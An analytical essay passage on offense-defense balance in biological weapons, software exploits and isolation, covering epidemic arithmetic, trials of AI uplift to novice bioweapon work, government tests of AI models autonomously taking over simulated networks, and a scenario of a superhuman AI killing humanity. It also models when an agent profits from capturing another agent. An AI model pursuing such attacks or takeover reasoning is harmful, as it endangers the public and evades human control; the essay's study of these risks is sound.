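As with layers of security, it matters whether the measures work independently. Suppose each measure blocks 70 percent of transmission because it works perfectly in 70 percent of buildings and is absent from the others. If both are in the same buildings, 30 percent of transmission continues and R is 3. In the standard simple epidemic model, where everybody mixes at random, about 94 percent of people would eventually catch the disease. A second measure blocks much more transmission in places that lack the first.

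It helps to combine different measures against airborne pathogens because each further reduction from cleaning indoor air takes more equipment than the last. Suppose ventilation replaces the air in a room twice an hour. If filters clean the equivalent of another six roomfuls an hour, the amount of pathogen in the air falls to 2/8, or a quarter. Far-ultraviolet light, which can inactivate airborne microbes, would have the same effect if it inactivated them at the same rate. A 90 percent reduction would require 18 extra roomfuls an hour, but a 70 percent reduction requires fewer than five. If equipment costs rise in proportion to the air cleaned, the 70 percent reduction costs about a quarter as much. Masks or early testing may then be a cheaper way to provide the rest of the protection.

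This calculation covers pathogens that have mixed into the air of a room. It is less relevant to two people talking face to face, who may get more protection from respirators, which are tightly fitting masks that filter the air their wearers breathe. An N95 respirator must filter out at least 95 percent of test particles to be certified, but air can leak around the edges, and people take respirators off to eat and sleep. If a respirator blocks 90 percent of infections when worn, but its owner wears it during only half of all risky contacts, it prevents 45 percent of infections. An office air filter is limited in the same way, because it doesn't protect workers on the bus home.

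Barriers that block too little transmission to stop an outbreak can still save many people. If R is 10 and barriers block 85 percent of transmission, R falls to 1.5 and the disease keeps spreading. In the simple model, about 58 percent of people would eventually catch it, compared with nearly everyone without barriers. The slower spread would also leave more time to develop a vaccine.

A community that expects repeated attacks may need to do more than stay just above the threshold. Each case that arrives from outside leads to an average of ten cases, including itself, before the chain ends if R is 0.9, but only two if R is 0.5.

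Whether such barriers make the domain defense-dominant depends on their cost. Clean air also prevents colds and influenza, so it can recover part of its cost even if nobody ever attacks. Most weapons lack this advantage, as does a vaccine against a weapon that nobody uses.

Attackers can protect themselves too. Like the border walls in the example from The Course Correct, filters in the attacker's own cities would make it safer for the attacker to release a disease. If only the attacker installs them, its victims remain as vulnerable as before.

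### Could defense catch up?

Amodei supports early detection, air purification, better protective equipment and faster vaccines, but has limited expectations for them. Future technology might shift the balance towards defense. Until then, he would rely mainly on preventing people from obtaining biological weapons, including by stopping AI systems from helping to make them.

Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, is more hopeful in *My response to AI 2027*. In one ending of AI 2027, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, a superhuman AI kills nearly all humans in 2030 with diseases that spread unnoticed. Buterin objects that the scenario gives the leading AI enormous new powers while everybody else's defenses barely improve. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the prairies with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can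 put sensors, lamps and filters in people's buildings.

He suggests that better air might reduce transmission by a factor of 4, telling people immediately when they are infected by a factor of 3, and strengthening the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Multiplied together, these give a factor of 18. He gives a range of 10 to 20 and writes that a reduction of that size would stop every existing airborne disease, even measles.

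Those figures are rough guesses, and measles leaves little room for error. Its R is usually put at between 12 and 18 in a population with no immunity. Reducing an R of 15 by a factor of 18 would bring it down to 0.83, and the disease would die out. If the reduction were only a factor of 10, the lower end of Buterin's range, R would be 1.5 and the disease would keep spreading. The estimate for air is also an average over every place where people infect one another. Filters that removed three-quarters of the danger but covered only 60 percent of transmission would reduce the total by 45 percent, far short of a factor of four.

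The reduction also depends on tests that can detect a disease nobody has seen before. If the tests missed it, people would not know to stay at home, and R would fall by a factor of six instead of 18. A disease with an R of 10 would then still have an R of about 1.7. For this reason, Buterin wants sensors that can recognise unfamiliar genetic sequences in the environment. He expects that if enough places used them, an attack would be very unlikely to reach the whole world unnoticed.

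Buterin thinks a biological war with an advanced AI would be extremely dangerous whatever people did. But he thinks a high probability that an attack would at least partly fail could deter an AI that already had a powerful position to lose. The risk of failure would be less of a deterrent to somebody who wanted to kill as many people as possible, since a partly failed attack might still kill millions.

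He also admits that his biological arguments don't cover mirror life, though he doubts that it could bring a sudden, complete victory. He says the defense works only if local authorities, rather than the attacking AI, control physical security, and if the AI can't persuade people that they need no defenses or disable those defenses by hacking. Sensors that give early warning of a disease, for example, would be useless if the attacker could switch them off.

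Amodei and Buterin disagree less than they seem to, because Amodei is describing a world in which most buildings have no such protection, and Buterin one in which advanced technology has made it cheap and common. The present advantage of attack could therefore be temporary. Nothing about how diseases spread requires defenders to identify a pathogen before they act. But an attacker needs to prepare only one attack, while defenders have to install barriers in most of the places where people meet and maintain them through long periods when nothing happens.

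### Who could make such a weapon?

For now, making a biological weapon takes a great deal of expertise. Amodei thinks people with this expertise usually have promising careers and little wish to commit mass murder, while most people who want to commit mass murder lack the skill and discipline. He worries that AI will remove this protection by giving would-be murderers the abilities of experts. Bostrom's calculation of how many people would destroy civilisation if they could does not account for any link between skill and motive, so it may overstate the danger while such weapons remain hard to make.

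The largest public trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), found little sign of this change. It gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that resemble stages in producing a virus. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use the leading large language models of mid-2025, without some of the usual safeguards. The main measure was completion of the three central tasks, which four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) and five of the 76 without (6.6 percent) achieved. The difference was not significant.

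So few people in either group succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. It had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. The AI group did get further at 21 of the 22 stages Hong and colleagues tracked. In an analysis they designed afterwards, they combined all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

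The models did much better on work done on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. They also did better than experts on three of the four tests with expert results. The models often scored even higher on their own, so the novices were not getting the most out of them.

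The difference between these results may come from the hands-on skills that laboratory work requires. But in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) found another cause in the conversations and notebooks from the trial by Hong and colleagues. The original analysis indicated that 56 people in the AI group had planned one task correctly, but Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had taken a workable plan into the laboratory, partly because the models often gave bad advice. Twelve people finished the task, so the success rate in the hands-on part might have been as high as 41 percent instead of 21 percent. Those who planned well may also have been better in the laboratory, so better advice would not necessarily have helped the others as much. Still, models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, and a new trial might find a larger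 effect.

Anthropic's own tests showed a similar change. *Anthropic bloqueia tentativas de criar armas biológicas com IA* (Último Segundo, 2026) reports that a laboratory experiment in 2024 found no evidence that the company's model Claude helped. In a later test, people spent up to two days writing a hypothetical plan to obtain biological weapons, and those who used newer versions of Claude scored higher and made fewer important errors. Carrying out such a plan is much harder than writing it, because it also takes practical skill, materials and persistence.

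Even a large effect on novices might raise the overall danger by less than one would expect. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought that if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as successful, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would double. State laboratories are a concern as well as novices. Anthropic has blocked pathogen-related requests that appear to have come from such laboratories abroad, according to Enikos.gr's *New York Times*, a Greek account of that newspaper's reporting. The same account quotes the Stanford biologist Drew Endy, who considers the effect of today's chatbots on biological risk relatively limited but thinks that models designed for biological research could change this.

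Efforts to keep such weapons out of reach are only as strong as their weakest link. Amodei cites a study in which 36 of 38 companies that make DNA to order supplied the genetic sequence of the 1918 influenza virus. When he wrote, American law did not require companies to screen their orders. The United States has since introduced new rules, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*, but an attacker can look for a supplier abroad that does not check. Some AI companies have also added systems that block dangerous answers. In some of Anthropic's models, these account for nearly 5 percent of running costs, so a competitor can save money by leaving them out. The research organisation RAND argues in Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* that no single safeguard is enough and that each should have others behind it.

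### What biological weapons have won

Biological weapons have won their owners very little so far. The United States gave up its offensive programme in 1969. The Soviet Union secretly expanded its own after signing the 1972 treaty that banned such weapons, but is not known to have gained any territory with them. The Japanese army spread plague and other diseases in China during the Second World War, killing many civilians and reportedly infecting some of its own soldiers, but Japan still lost the war.

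Terrorists have done no better. The anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001 seem to have come from Bruce Ivins, a biodefense researcher. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 14 people on the Tokyo subway in 1995 with nerve gas rather than a pathogen. Amodei points out that neither attack involved a contagious disease, because even these people could not make or obtain one. The record therefore shows that such weapons have been difficult to make and use, but not what would happen if making and using them became easy.

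Disease has nevertheless helped invaders take an enormous amount of land. After 1492, smallpox, measles and other diseases from Europe killed a large part of the population of the Americas and made conquest much easier. The newcomers mostly did not spread these diseases deliberately, but they benefited from the deaths in a way that the owners of biological weapons never have, because they had more immunity than their victims and were ready to settle the land. Bullfrogs that carry chytrid fungus are in a similar position.

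Immunity makes a large difference in the model of aggression. Suppose releasing a disease uses up 1 percent of an attacker's resources and works half the time. If it works, the attacker settles the empty land and adds 30 percent to what it has. With probability b, the disease comes back and destroys half of the attacker's resources. Leaving out retaliation, the average return is

0.5 × 0.30 − 0.01 − 0.50b = 0.14 − 0.50b.

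The attacker gains on average if b is below 28 percent. If the two sides have similar bodies and trade with each other, b might be 80 percent, and the attacker would lose 26 percent on average. If the attacker is immune, it gains 14 percent.

Retaliation would lower these returns, but only if the victims could identify the attacker. Investigators have improved since 2001 but are still not fully ready to establish who was responsible for a biological attack, according to a Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense report summarised by Homeland Security News Wire. Barriers to transmission help even if the attacker is never identified, because they reduce the chance that the attack works. With these numbers, however, they would have to reduce that chance from 50 percent to about 3 percent before an immune attacker stopped making a profit.

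## Software exploits

An exploit uses a flaw in a program to make a computer do something its owner did not intend. A programmer can remove such a flaw, whereas nobody can make a human body incapable of infection. Once every copy of the program has been successfully repaired, the exploit stops working. Attackers therefore depend on a stock of flaws that defenders could in principle eliminate, and the long-run balance between attack and defense depends on whether defenders ever eliminate it.

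### Why more searching can help attackers first

The flaws most useful to an attacker are zero-days, which defenders have not yet found. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli attack on an Iranian nuclear facility, used four of them. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) models what happens as both sides get better at finding flaws. In the model, attackers benefit at first and defenders benefit later.

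A simple version has a program with a fixed number of flaws. Each side finds any given flaw with probability x, and one side's luck has no effect on the other's. An attacker can use a flaw that it has found and the defender has missed, so the share of flaws open to attack is

x(1 − x).

If each side finds a tenth of the flaws, 9 percent are open to attack. The share peaks at 25 percent when each side finds half, then falls to 9 percent when each finds nine-tenths and to zero when each finds everything. When both sides find little, the attacker can use nearly everything it discovers because they rarely find the same flaws, but when both find a lot, the defender has already repaired most of what the attacker discovers.

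The original model uses effort instead of probability. If there are N flaws, and the attacker has enough effort to find A of them and the defender has enough to find D, the attacker can expect A × (N − D)/N zero-days. This gives the same curve when efforts are equal, but also covers unequal efforts. If the defender always finds twice as many flaws as the attacker, the attacker's expected zero-days peak at 12.5 percent of all flaws, and the defender has found every flaw by the time the attacker has found half. If the attacker finds twice as many as the defender, the peak is 50 percent, but the share still falls to zero as the defender finds the rest. In this model, an attacker with more resources can delay the loss of its zero-days but can't prevent it.

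Ground invasions follow a similar pattern. Small armies leave gaps along a border. If both armies grow, the attacker can at first push more troops through those gaps, but the gaps close once the defender has enough troops to hold the whole border. France did not extend the Maginot Line, its chain of border forts, along the Belgian frontier, apparently in part because of the cost, and Germany invaded through the gap. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that doubling both sides' resources would have helped the defense.

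The defender gains the later advantage only if it can cover every point and if covering a point protects it. Missile defense probably fails this test. If two interceptors meet each missile and each has a 70 percent chance of hitting it, 9 percent of the missiles get through, whether the attacker fires 100 or 1,000. Doubling both sides' forces therefore doubles the damage. Software seems to favor the defender more because a good repair stops an exploit every time. But if one repair in 50 were faulty, a program with 1,000 flaws would still have 20 openings after the defender had found and repaired every flaw.

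### How many flaws are few enough?

When there are many flaws, even a small share of them can leave the attacker a way in. The table applies the simple version to 1,000 flaws. In the last column, the attacker has to pass three layers of defense, each requiring its own exploit, and the flaws are divided equally among the layers.

| Share each side finds | Average number of open flaws | Chance that at least one is open | Chance that all three layers have one |
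|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 250 | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 90% | 90 | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 99% | 9.9 | over 99.9% | 89% |
| 99.9% | 1.0 | 63% | 2.3% |
| 99.99% | 0.1 | 10% | under 0.01% |

When each side finds 99 percent of the flaws, there are 96 percent fewer openings than at the peak, but an attacker who needs only one is almost as well off as before. Layers of defense make little difference at that point but become extremely useful at 99.9 percent, when the attacker may have an exploit for one of the three layers but probably lacks exploits for the other two.

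Finding 99.9 percent of the flaws instead of 90 percent might not take an enormous effort. If each hour of searching found the same fraction of the remaining flaws, the search would take only three times as long. The last flaws are probably harder to find than the first, but this is true for attackers as well as defenders.

The table's figures also depend on the two sides searching independently. If some flaws are easier to spot, or both sides use similar tools, they will tend to find the same ones. Suppose each side finds 90 percent of 1,000 flaws. If they search independently, the attacker finds 90 flaws that the defender has missed, but if the defender has found 97 percent of the flaws the attacker finds, that number falls to 27. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that highly optimised tools might find more of the same flaws than human searchers do, which would favour the defender.

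Some recent evidence points to such overlap. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that the developers of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, have seen several cases in which AI tools identified a security flaw and a different researcher later found it independently. The developers now plan to release fixes more often instead of saving them up. Overlap helps a defender who fixes flaws quickly, but if the defender is slow, an attacker is likely to find the same flaw before it is fixed.

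### Few flaws or an endless supply?

In a 2014 talk, the security researcher Dan Geer asked whether software flaws are sparse or dense. Suppose an attacker can find ten flaws in a program and the defender repairs 90 at random. If the program has 100 flaws, the attacker is left with one on average. If it has 100,000, the attacker is left with 9.99, so the repairs barely help. Geer proposed that the United States government offer ten times any other buyer's price for newly found flaws and then publish them all, a plan that would make sense only if flaws were sparse.

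In *Is finding security holes a good idea*, Rescorla looked for evidence that finding and repairing flaws was making software better, and did not see a substantial improvement. The data could not rule out that people find flaws in a given program at a constant rate for long periods, as they would if the supply were practically endless.

Rescorla also doubted that keeping quiet about a flaw does much harm, since attackers may never find it. In a 2004 email discussion, a critic replied that in his experience different people often find the same bugs. Rescorla agreed that the question was open and needed more study. If software has many flaws and different people rarely find the same ones, defenders gain little by searching, and publishing a fix may even help attackers by showing them where to look.

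The best-known reply came from a study of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers are unusually careful about security. In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter (2006) followed it through 7.5 years and fifteen versions. In the latest version, 61 percent of the code predated the study period and had not changed since. The original code accounted for 62 percent of reported flaws. Ozment and Schechter found strong statistical evidence that reports of these old flaws were becoming less frequent.

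The decline was slow, however. Half of the old flaws took at least 2.6 years to be found. If the number remaining halved every 2.6 years, 1,000 flaws would take about 17 years to fall to ten and 26 years to fall to one. *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (Ozment, 2005) had predicted a faster decline, but in the larger data set of 2006 the decline began later and was slower.

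*Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time*, by Shi, Zou and colleagues, extended the study to 22 years of OpenBSD and added nine years of Firefox. Both became more secure with age, but today's developers did not necessarily write safer code than their predecessors. This matters because developers keep adding code. In the 2006 study, the new code in each version had between 0 and 0.033 reported flaws per thousand lines. A program that gained a million lines a year at the higher density would gain at least 33 flaws a year, and probably more, because people keep finding flaws in code long after its release.

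Fewer reports might also mean that fewer people were looking. *Software Security Economics* (Neuhaus and Plattner, 2012) examined 292 vulnerability reports for Mozilla, which makes Firefox, and 21 for the server program Tomcat. In both projects, the number of people making security repairs changed in proportion to the number of repairs. More flaws may have drawn in more people, or having more people may have led to more repairs, so the count alone can't show how many flaws were left.

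AI tools have since made searching much easier, and discoveries have jumped. Hackaday reports that by November 2026 Microsoft had issued more than 5,100 security fixes that year, including nearly 1,100 in November, compared with an average of about 100 a month in 2025. Decades of human searching had evidently missed a great many flaws. In the simple model, defenders had probably been at a low x, where better tools for both sides favour the attacker. But a large finite stock of flaws would also produce a surge. If the stock were being depleted, discoveries would later fall while the search continued at full strength, and it is too early to look for that.

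Most of these flaws may be of little use to an attacker. Researchers entered roughly 95,000 in the main public catalogue in 2026, but only about 200 of those had reached the US government's list of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. The list leaves out attacks that nobody noticed, but even if the true number were ten times as high, it would be about 2 percent of the total. Defenders would have much less work if they could tell which flaws attackers would use.

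Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) report in *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* that the security expert Bruce Schneier expects tools to eventually find and repair every flaw in a given program. That would leave attackers nothing to exploit in a program that never changed. If a program keeps growing, defenders also have to find flaws faster than programmers add them, unless safer languages or mathematical proofs keep new flaws out.

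### Repairs lag behind discoveries

In the model, a flaw is harmless as soon as the defender finds it. Project Glasswing, which Anthropic began in April 2026, shows that this assumption is far from realistic. The project gives selected companies and developers access to Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that is very good at finding flaws. Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse.

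By May, the scan had produced 23,019 findings, of which the model rated 6,202 as serious. According to Techzine, outside security firms checked 1,752 of them and confirmed 90.6 percent, but developers had repaired only 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them. Serious flaws took an average of two weeks to repair. Some of the developers, many of them volunteers, asked Anthropic to slow down.

The gap between findings and fixes then widened. In September, VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities, counted 26,153 findings in Anthropic's public record, of which 202 were marked as fixed. By November there were 37,966 findings and 217 fixes, or nearly 800 new findings for each new fix, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*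 (Poireault, 2026) reports that Anthropic had passed on only 4,866 findings to developers because people have to check them first.

These figures probably make defense look worse than it is. The public record covers only the open-source flaws that Anthropic reports itself, so it omits whatever partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fix in their own products, as KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out. Anthropic reported in May that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks had more than five times as many fixes as usual. Some findings are also not worth fixing. The developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found it strange that developers had fixed almost nothing, and complained that Anthropic had released too little detail for outsiders to understand why.

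Once a repair exists, users still have to install it. Kumari, in *AI makes finding open source flaws easier*, describes a report by IBM and Red Hat that cites two studies of the delay. Serious flaws in applications took an average of 54.81 days to fix, and half of the flaws in components from other suppliers remained after 358 days. The report also modelled a flaw in a common component that 285,000 business applications might contain. Fixing all of these applications separately could take 5.7 million hours and cost $712.5 million, or about 20 hours and $2,500 per application.

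Finding a flaw in shared code is close to Hirshleifer's best-shot rule, because one skilled team can write a repair for everybody. Installing the repair is more like maintaining a dike, since each organisation has to do its own part. Better tools for finding flaws therefore remove the first problem but still leave each organisation to install the repair.

The delay can leave attackers a way in even if defenders eventually find every flaw. Suppose attackers learn of ten usable flaws in a lineage's software each year, at random times, and each stays open for 55 days. On average 1.5 are open at once, and at least one is open 78 percent of the time. If the lineage repaired each flaw within a day, it would be exposed less than 3 percent of the time. In this example, the speed of repair matters far more than whether the supply of flaws ever ends.

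Attackers can move quickly too. News of a flaw in some OpenSSH installations spread in November 2026, and attackers were exploiting it by the following week. The US government gave its agencies three days to install the fix. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) now advises organisations to deal with flaws in exposed systems within hours, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

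Patches written in a hurry can be faulty. The share of open-source patches later found to be incomplete or easy to get around rose about eightfold in 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Incomplete security patches show hackers where to look next* (2026). Closer scrutiny may explain part of the increase, since patches for flaws that attackers had already used were about four times as likely to fail as other patches from the same companies. Developers of the email program Roundcube patched one flaw in March and needed three more patches, the last in August. Attackers also learn from each incomplete patch which part of the program to study.

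Installing every update immediately is also risky, because the update itself may be malicious. In December 2024, attackers broke into the system that prepared releases of Ultralytics, a program for analysing images, and added harmful code to four of them. A user who waited a few days to update might have avoided that attack, but would have stayed exposed to any flaws that a genuine update fixed.

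Attackers can also deceive people, a problem Garfinkel and Dafoe leave for later work. An attacker who writes to 1,000 employees may need to fool only one. Finding a software flaw helps the defender remove it, but a person who has learned to recognise one trick may fall for the next. Defenders can still limit the damage. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview helped a bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after someone took over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls.

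### Attacks on simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, measures how far AI models can get in a cyberattack without human help. One of its tests simulates a company network in which a complete takeover requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the takeover, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

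A month later, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the first simulation in six of ten attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing*. It also completed a second simulation, which no model had done before, in three of ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the first simulation in three of ten. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, and both new models were ahead of that trend.

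These were easy targets. The attacker began inside the network, nobody was defending it, and setting off an alarm had no consequences. AISI therefore spent five months building a harder test called Zero Energy, which had stronger security and no deliberate route through. The NCSC reviewed the design and found no complete way through, and AISI expected no public model to succeed in 2026, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

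Two models solved the simulation the first time AISI used it. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra completed all twelve runs, at a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours, and that the slightly older GPT-6 Astra completed all eleven runs that were not cut short, at medians of $429 and 42.6 hours. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) confirms that GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time.

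The result is striking mainly because experts had tried to secure the network and believed they had left no complete route for an attack. But a setup error made the test easier than they intended by letting the models reach internal servers from the start, though without passwords. The network also had no security staff, was smaller than a real company's, lacked the latest software patches, and had one standard protection turned off. OpenAI's usual safeguards against such use were off too. The NCSC warns that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-secured organisation or evade a capable security team, but it adds that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

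A network's owner could run the same search first, for a few hundred dollars, and close a route that the designers and the NCSC had missed. Defenders have a head start for now because the companies that make the best models restrict how people use them. The NCSC expects this advantage to be short, with comparable abilities appearing during 2027 in models that anyone can download. If defenders replaced faulty components no faster than in the study that IBM and Red Hat cite, about half of the flaws known today would remain after another year.

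For now, software looks offense-dominant wherever owners are slow to make repairs. A successful run in the test cost far less than the $2,500 that IBM and Red Hat estimated for repairing one application. That comparison is rough, because it leaves out what an attacker would spend on getting into a real network and avoiding capture, and because one repair can stop many attackers. The long-run balance is much less certain, and could favour defenders if they automate checking, writing and installing repairs as thoroughly as finding flaws.

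### What an exploit can win

An attacker who uses a software exploit can take what the victim owned intact, whereas one who uses a pathogen may gain only empty land. Money is the simplest case. In February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, and the FBI blamed North Korea. A poor and isolated state thus appears to have taken a large sum from a distant victim without sending soldiers.

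Secrets are different because the victim keeps its own copy. A company that steals a rival's research saves years of work, while the rival loses only the advantage of being the only one to have it. The rival may not notice the theft, in which case it can't retaliate.

Some attacks only destroy or disrupt. Stuxnet damaged Iranian equipment but gave its makers nothing they could use. An AI-assisted attack disabled some online services of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions for days, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Such attacks help an aggressor grow only if they weaken a close rival or clear the way for something else.

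Controlling a computer can be more valuable than a single theft, because the computer keeps working for the attacker and can help attack others. How much it yields depends on how long the attacker keeps it. If an intrusion uses ten units of resources and the machine then produces one unit a day, the attacker has to hold it for more than ten days to gain anything. If the owner recovers the machine after one day, the attacker loses nine units even though the break-in succeeded. Quick recovery can therefore make aggression unprofitable in a domain where prevention would take too many resources.

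For agents that run on computers, an exploit could capture the agent itself. Whoever controlled the machine might be able to copy the agent, stop it or change its aims, and would gain access to everything it could use, including any weapons it had been keeping for retaliation. An agent with altered aims would no longer belong to its old lineage and might willingly use its skills for its captor, whereas human conquerors have to guard people who may resent them.

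In the earlier model of aggression, stealing with exploits returned 0.5 percent on average. Capturing an equally rich agent would double the attacker's resources, so with the same costs the same return would require only a 2 percent chance of success:

0.02 × 1 − 0.01 − 0.005 = 0.005.

Ordinary theft was already unprofitable at a 35 percent chance of success, but the defender would have to keep the chance below 1.5 percent to make capturing a whole agent unprofitable.

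The defender could also make each successful attack less valuable. If it divided its resources equally among 100 separately secured machines, none of which could control the others, a breach would capture only 1 percent of those resources. The attacker would then lose 0.5 percent on average even if every attack succeeded, unless the same flaw gave it access to many machines at once.

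## Isolation and redundant copies

People can divide what they have among islands or star systems, and an agent can divide what it has among separately secured machines. A lineage can cut the routes between its parts, or keep spare copies of whatever it can't do without. Spare copies help little without some separation, because an attack that can reach all of them may destroy all of them.

### When separation pays

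An isolated lineage trades less, learns less from others and has to make things it could have bought. Suppose isolation lowers its growth rate by d per period, while staying in contact exposes it to attacks that destroy a fraction h of its resources per period on average. The lineage then grows faster in isolation when d is less than h.

However, h depends on how many other lineages stay in contact, because a disease or a computer worm has fewer carriers once many have cut themselves off. Suppose d is 0.5 percent, and h is 2 percent multiplied by the share of lineages still in contact. When all are in contact, h is 2 percent, and a lineage does better by leaving. Once three-quarters have left, h is 0.5 percent, and the remaining quarter have no reason to follow. If more left anyway, h would fall below d and some would return. Full isolation is therefore unstable in this example, and an attacker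 can still reach a quarter of the population.

d could also fall as others leave, because contact is worth less with fewer trading partners, and that would change the result. If d were 1 percent times the share still in contact, it would always be half of h, and everyone would end up isolated. Full isolation is stable only if the benefits of contact shrink about as fast as its dangers.

Boyd, Baker and colleagues estimated both sides of this comparison for New Zealand in *Protecting an island nation from extreme pandemic threats* (2017). In their milder scenario, a pandemic half as deadly as the influenza of 1918 kills 12,400 people and costs the country NZ$14.4 billion, mostly from the value they assign to the lost lives. Closing the border to travellers for 26 weeks prevents all of this and costs about NZ$3.4 billion in lost tourism.

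Closure costs far more if trade stops as well. In the most extreme scenario, in which 2.75 percent of the population would otherwise die, 26 weeks without trade would avoid about NZ$121 billion in harm and leave New Zealand NZ$54 billion better off, which implies that the closure itself costs about NZ$67 billion. If the pandemic is three times as deadly as in the milder scenario, 26 weeks without trade cost more than they save, but 12 weeks are still worthwhile.

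A closure may also fail. Boyd and colleagues consider one that lets the milder pandemic in and reduces cases by only 10 percent. New Zealand then loses NZ$3.7 billion by closing, whereas it gains NZ$9.3 billion if the closure succeeds and tourism recovers gradually. With those figures, closing the border pays on average if it has more than about a 28 percent chance of working.

### What islands gain and lose

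The sea isolated the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean without anyone having to close a border, and Assadi gives them as a possible example of foragers protected from farmers. But the foragers could not control this protection, and it disappeared when other people built better ships. Britain founded a penal settlement there in 1858. Violence and diseases such as measles then reduced one group, the Great Andamanese, from several thousand people to 19 by 1961. The people of North Sentinel Island still live by foraging and drive visitors away, but the sea no longer protects them from anyone with a motorboat. They now depend on an Indian law that forbids outsiders to approach.

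Quarantine is meant to keep the protection of distance while ships continue to arrive. *Protective Effect of Maritime Quarantine in South Pacific Jurisdictions, 1918–19 Influenza Pandemic* (McLeod, Baker and colleagues, 2008) covers 11 places, four of which had strict quarantine. American Samoa kept everyone aboard arriving ships under observation for five days, and the other three had a seven-day rule. The table gives death rates for eight of the 11 places.

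| Place | Quarantine | Influenza deaths per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---:|
| American Samoa | strict | 0 |
| Tasmania | strict | 0.8 |
| Mainland Australia | strict | 2.4 |
| New Caledonia | strict | under 10 |
| New Zealand | none | 7.4 |
| Fiji | partial | 52 |
| Tahiti | partial | 190 |
| Western Samoa | none | 220 |

The two Samoas are the most useful comparison, because they are close neighbours with the same language and culture. Western Samoa lost about a fifth of its people in the 1918 influenza pandemic, the worst death rate on record for any country or territory. A lack of food and medical help added to the toll. American Samoa kept the disease out until 1920, and even then recorded no influenza deaths among its roughly 8,000 people.

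New Zealand had a fairly low death rate without systematic border controls, so quarantine can't explain all the differences in the table. The populations also differed in poverty, crowding and perhaps existing immunity. McLeod and colleagues suggest, though without good evidence, that the virus may have become milder by the time it reached the places that had delayed it. If so, even a quarantine that eventually failed could have saved many lives.

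Small exceptions can make a quarantine fail. Fiji and Tahiti released passengers without symptoms, and the disease got in. *Back to the Future*, a review of the 1918 pandemic, reports that most countries that tried maritime quarantine failed, either because the virus had already arrived or because infected people who were not yet ill carried it ashore. Reducing traffic is rarely enough either. If one traveller in 1,000 is infectious, 100 arrivals have a 10 percent chance of including at least one carrier, and 1,000 arrivals have a 63 percent chance. *Small islands and pandemic influenza*, a modelling study, found that few island nations could rely on travel cuts alone.

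Isolation can also make people more vulnerable to the first disease that gets through. When measles reached some Pacific islands in the 19th century, it killed up to a quarter of the population, according to *Rapid mortality transition of Pacific Islands in the 19th century*. People had no immunity, and so many adults fell ill at once that few could care for the sick. Later measles epidemics in Fiji killed a smaller share of those infected, and such deadly outbreaks ended once air travel reached the most remote islands. Averaging h over a short, quiet period can therefore make isolation look safer than it is.

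### Refuges during a pandemic

Some researchers want to prepare isolated places as refuges, so that part of humanity would survive a pandemic that killed nearly everyone else. *The Prioritization of Island Nations as Refuges from Extreme Pandemics* (Boyd and Wilson, 2020) proposes a way to rank candidates and tries it on 20 island states. *Pandemic Refuges* (Baum and Adams, 2022) distinguishes between closed refuges, which allow no contact with the outside, and open ones, which allow some contact and contain any outbreaks. An open refuge is less safe but can keep trading and help survivors elsewhere.

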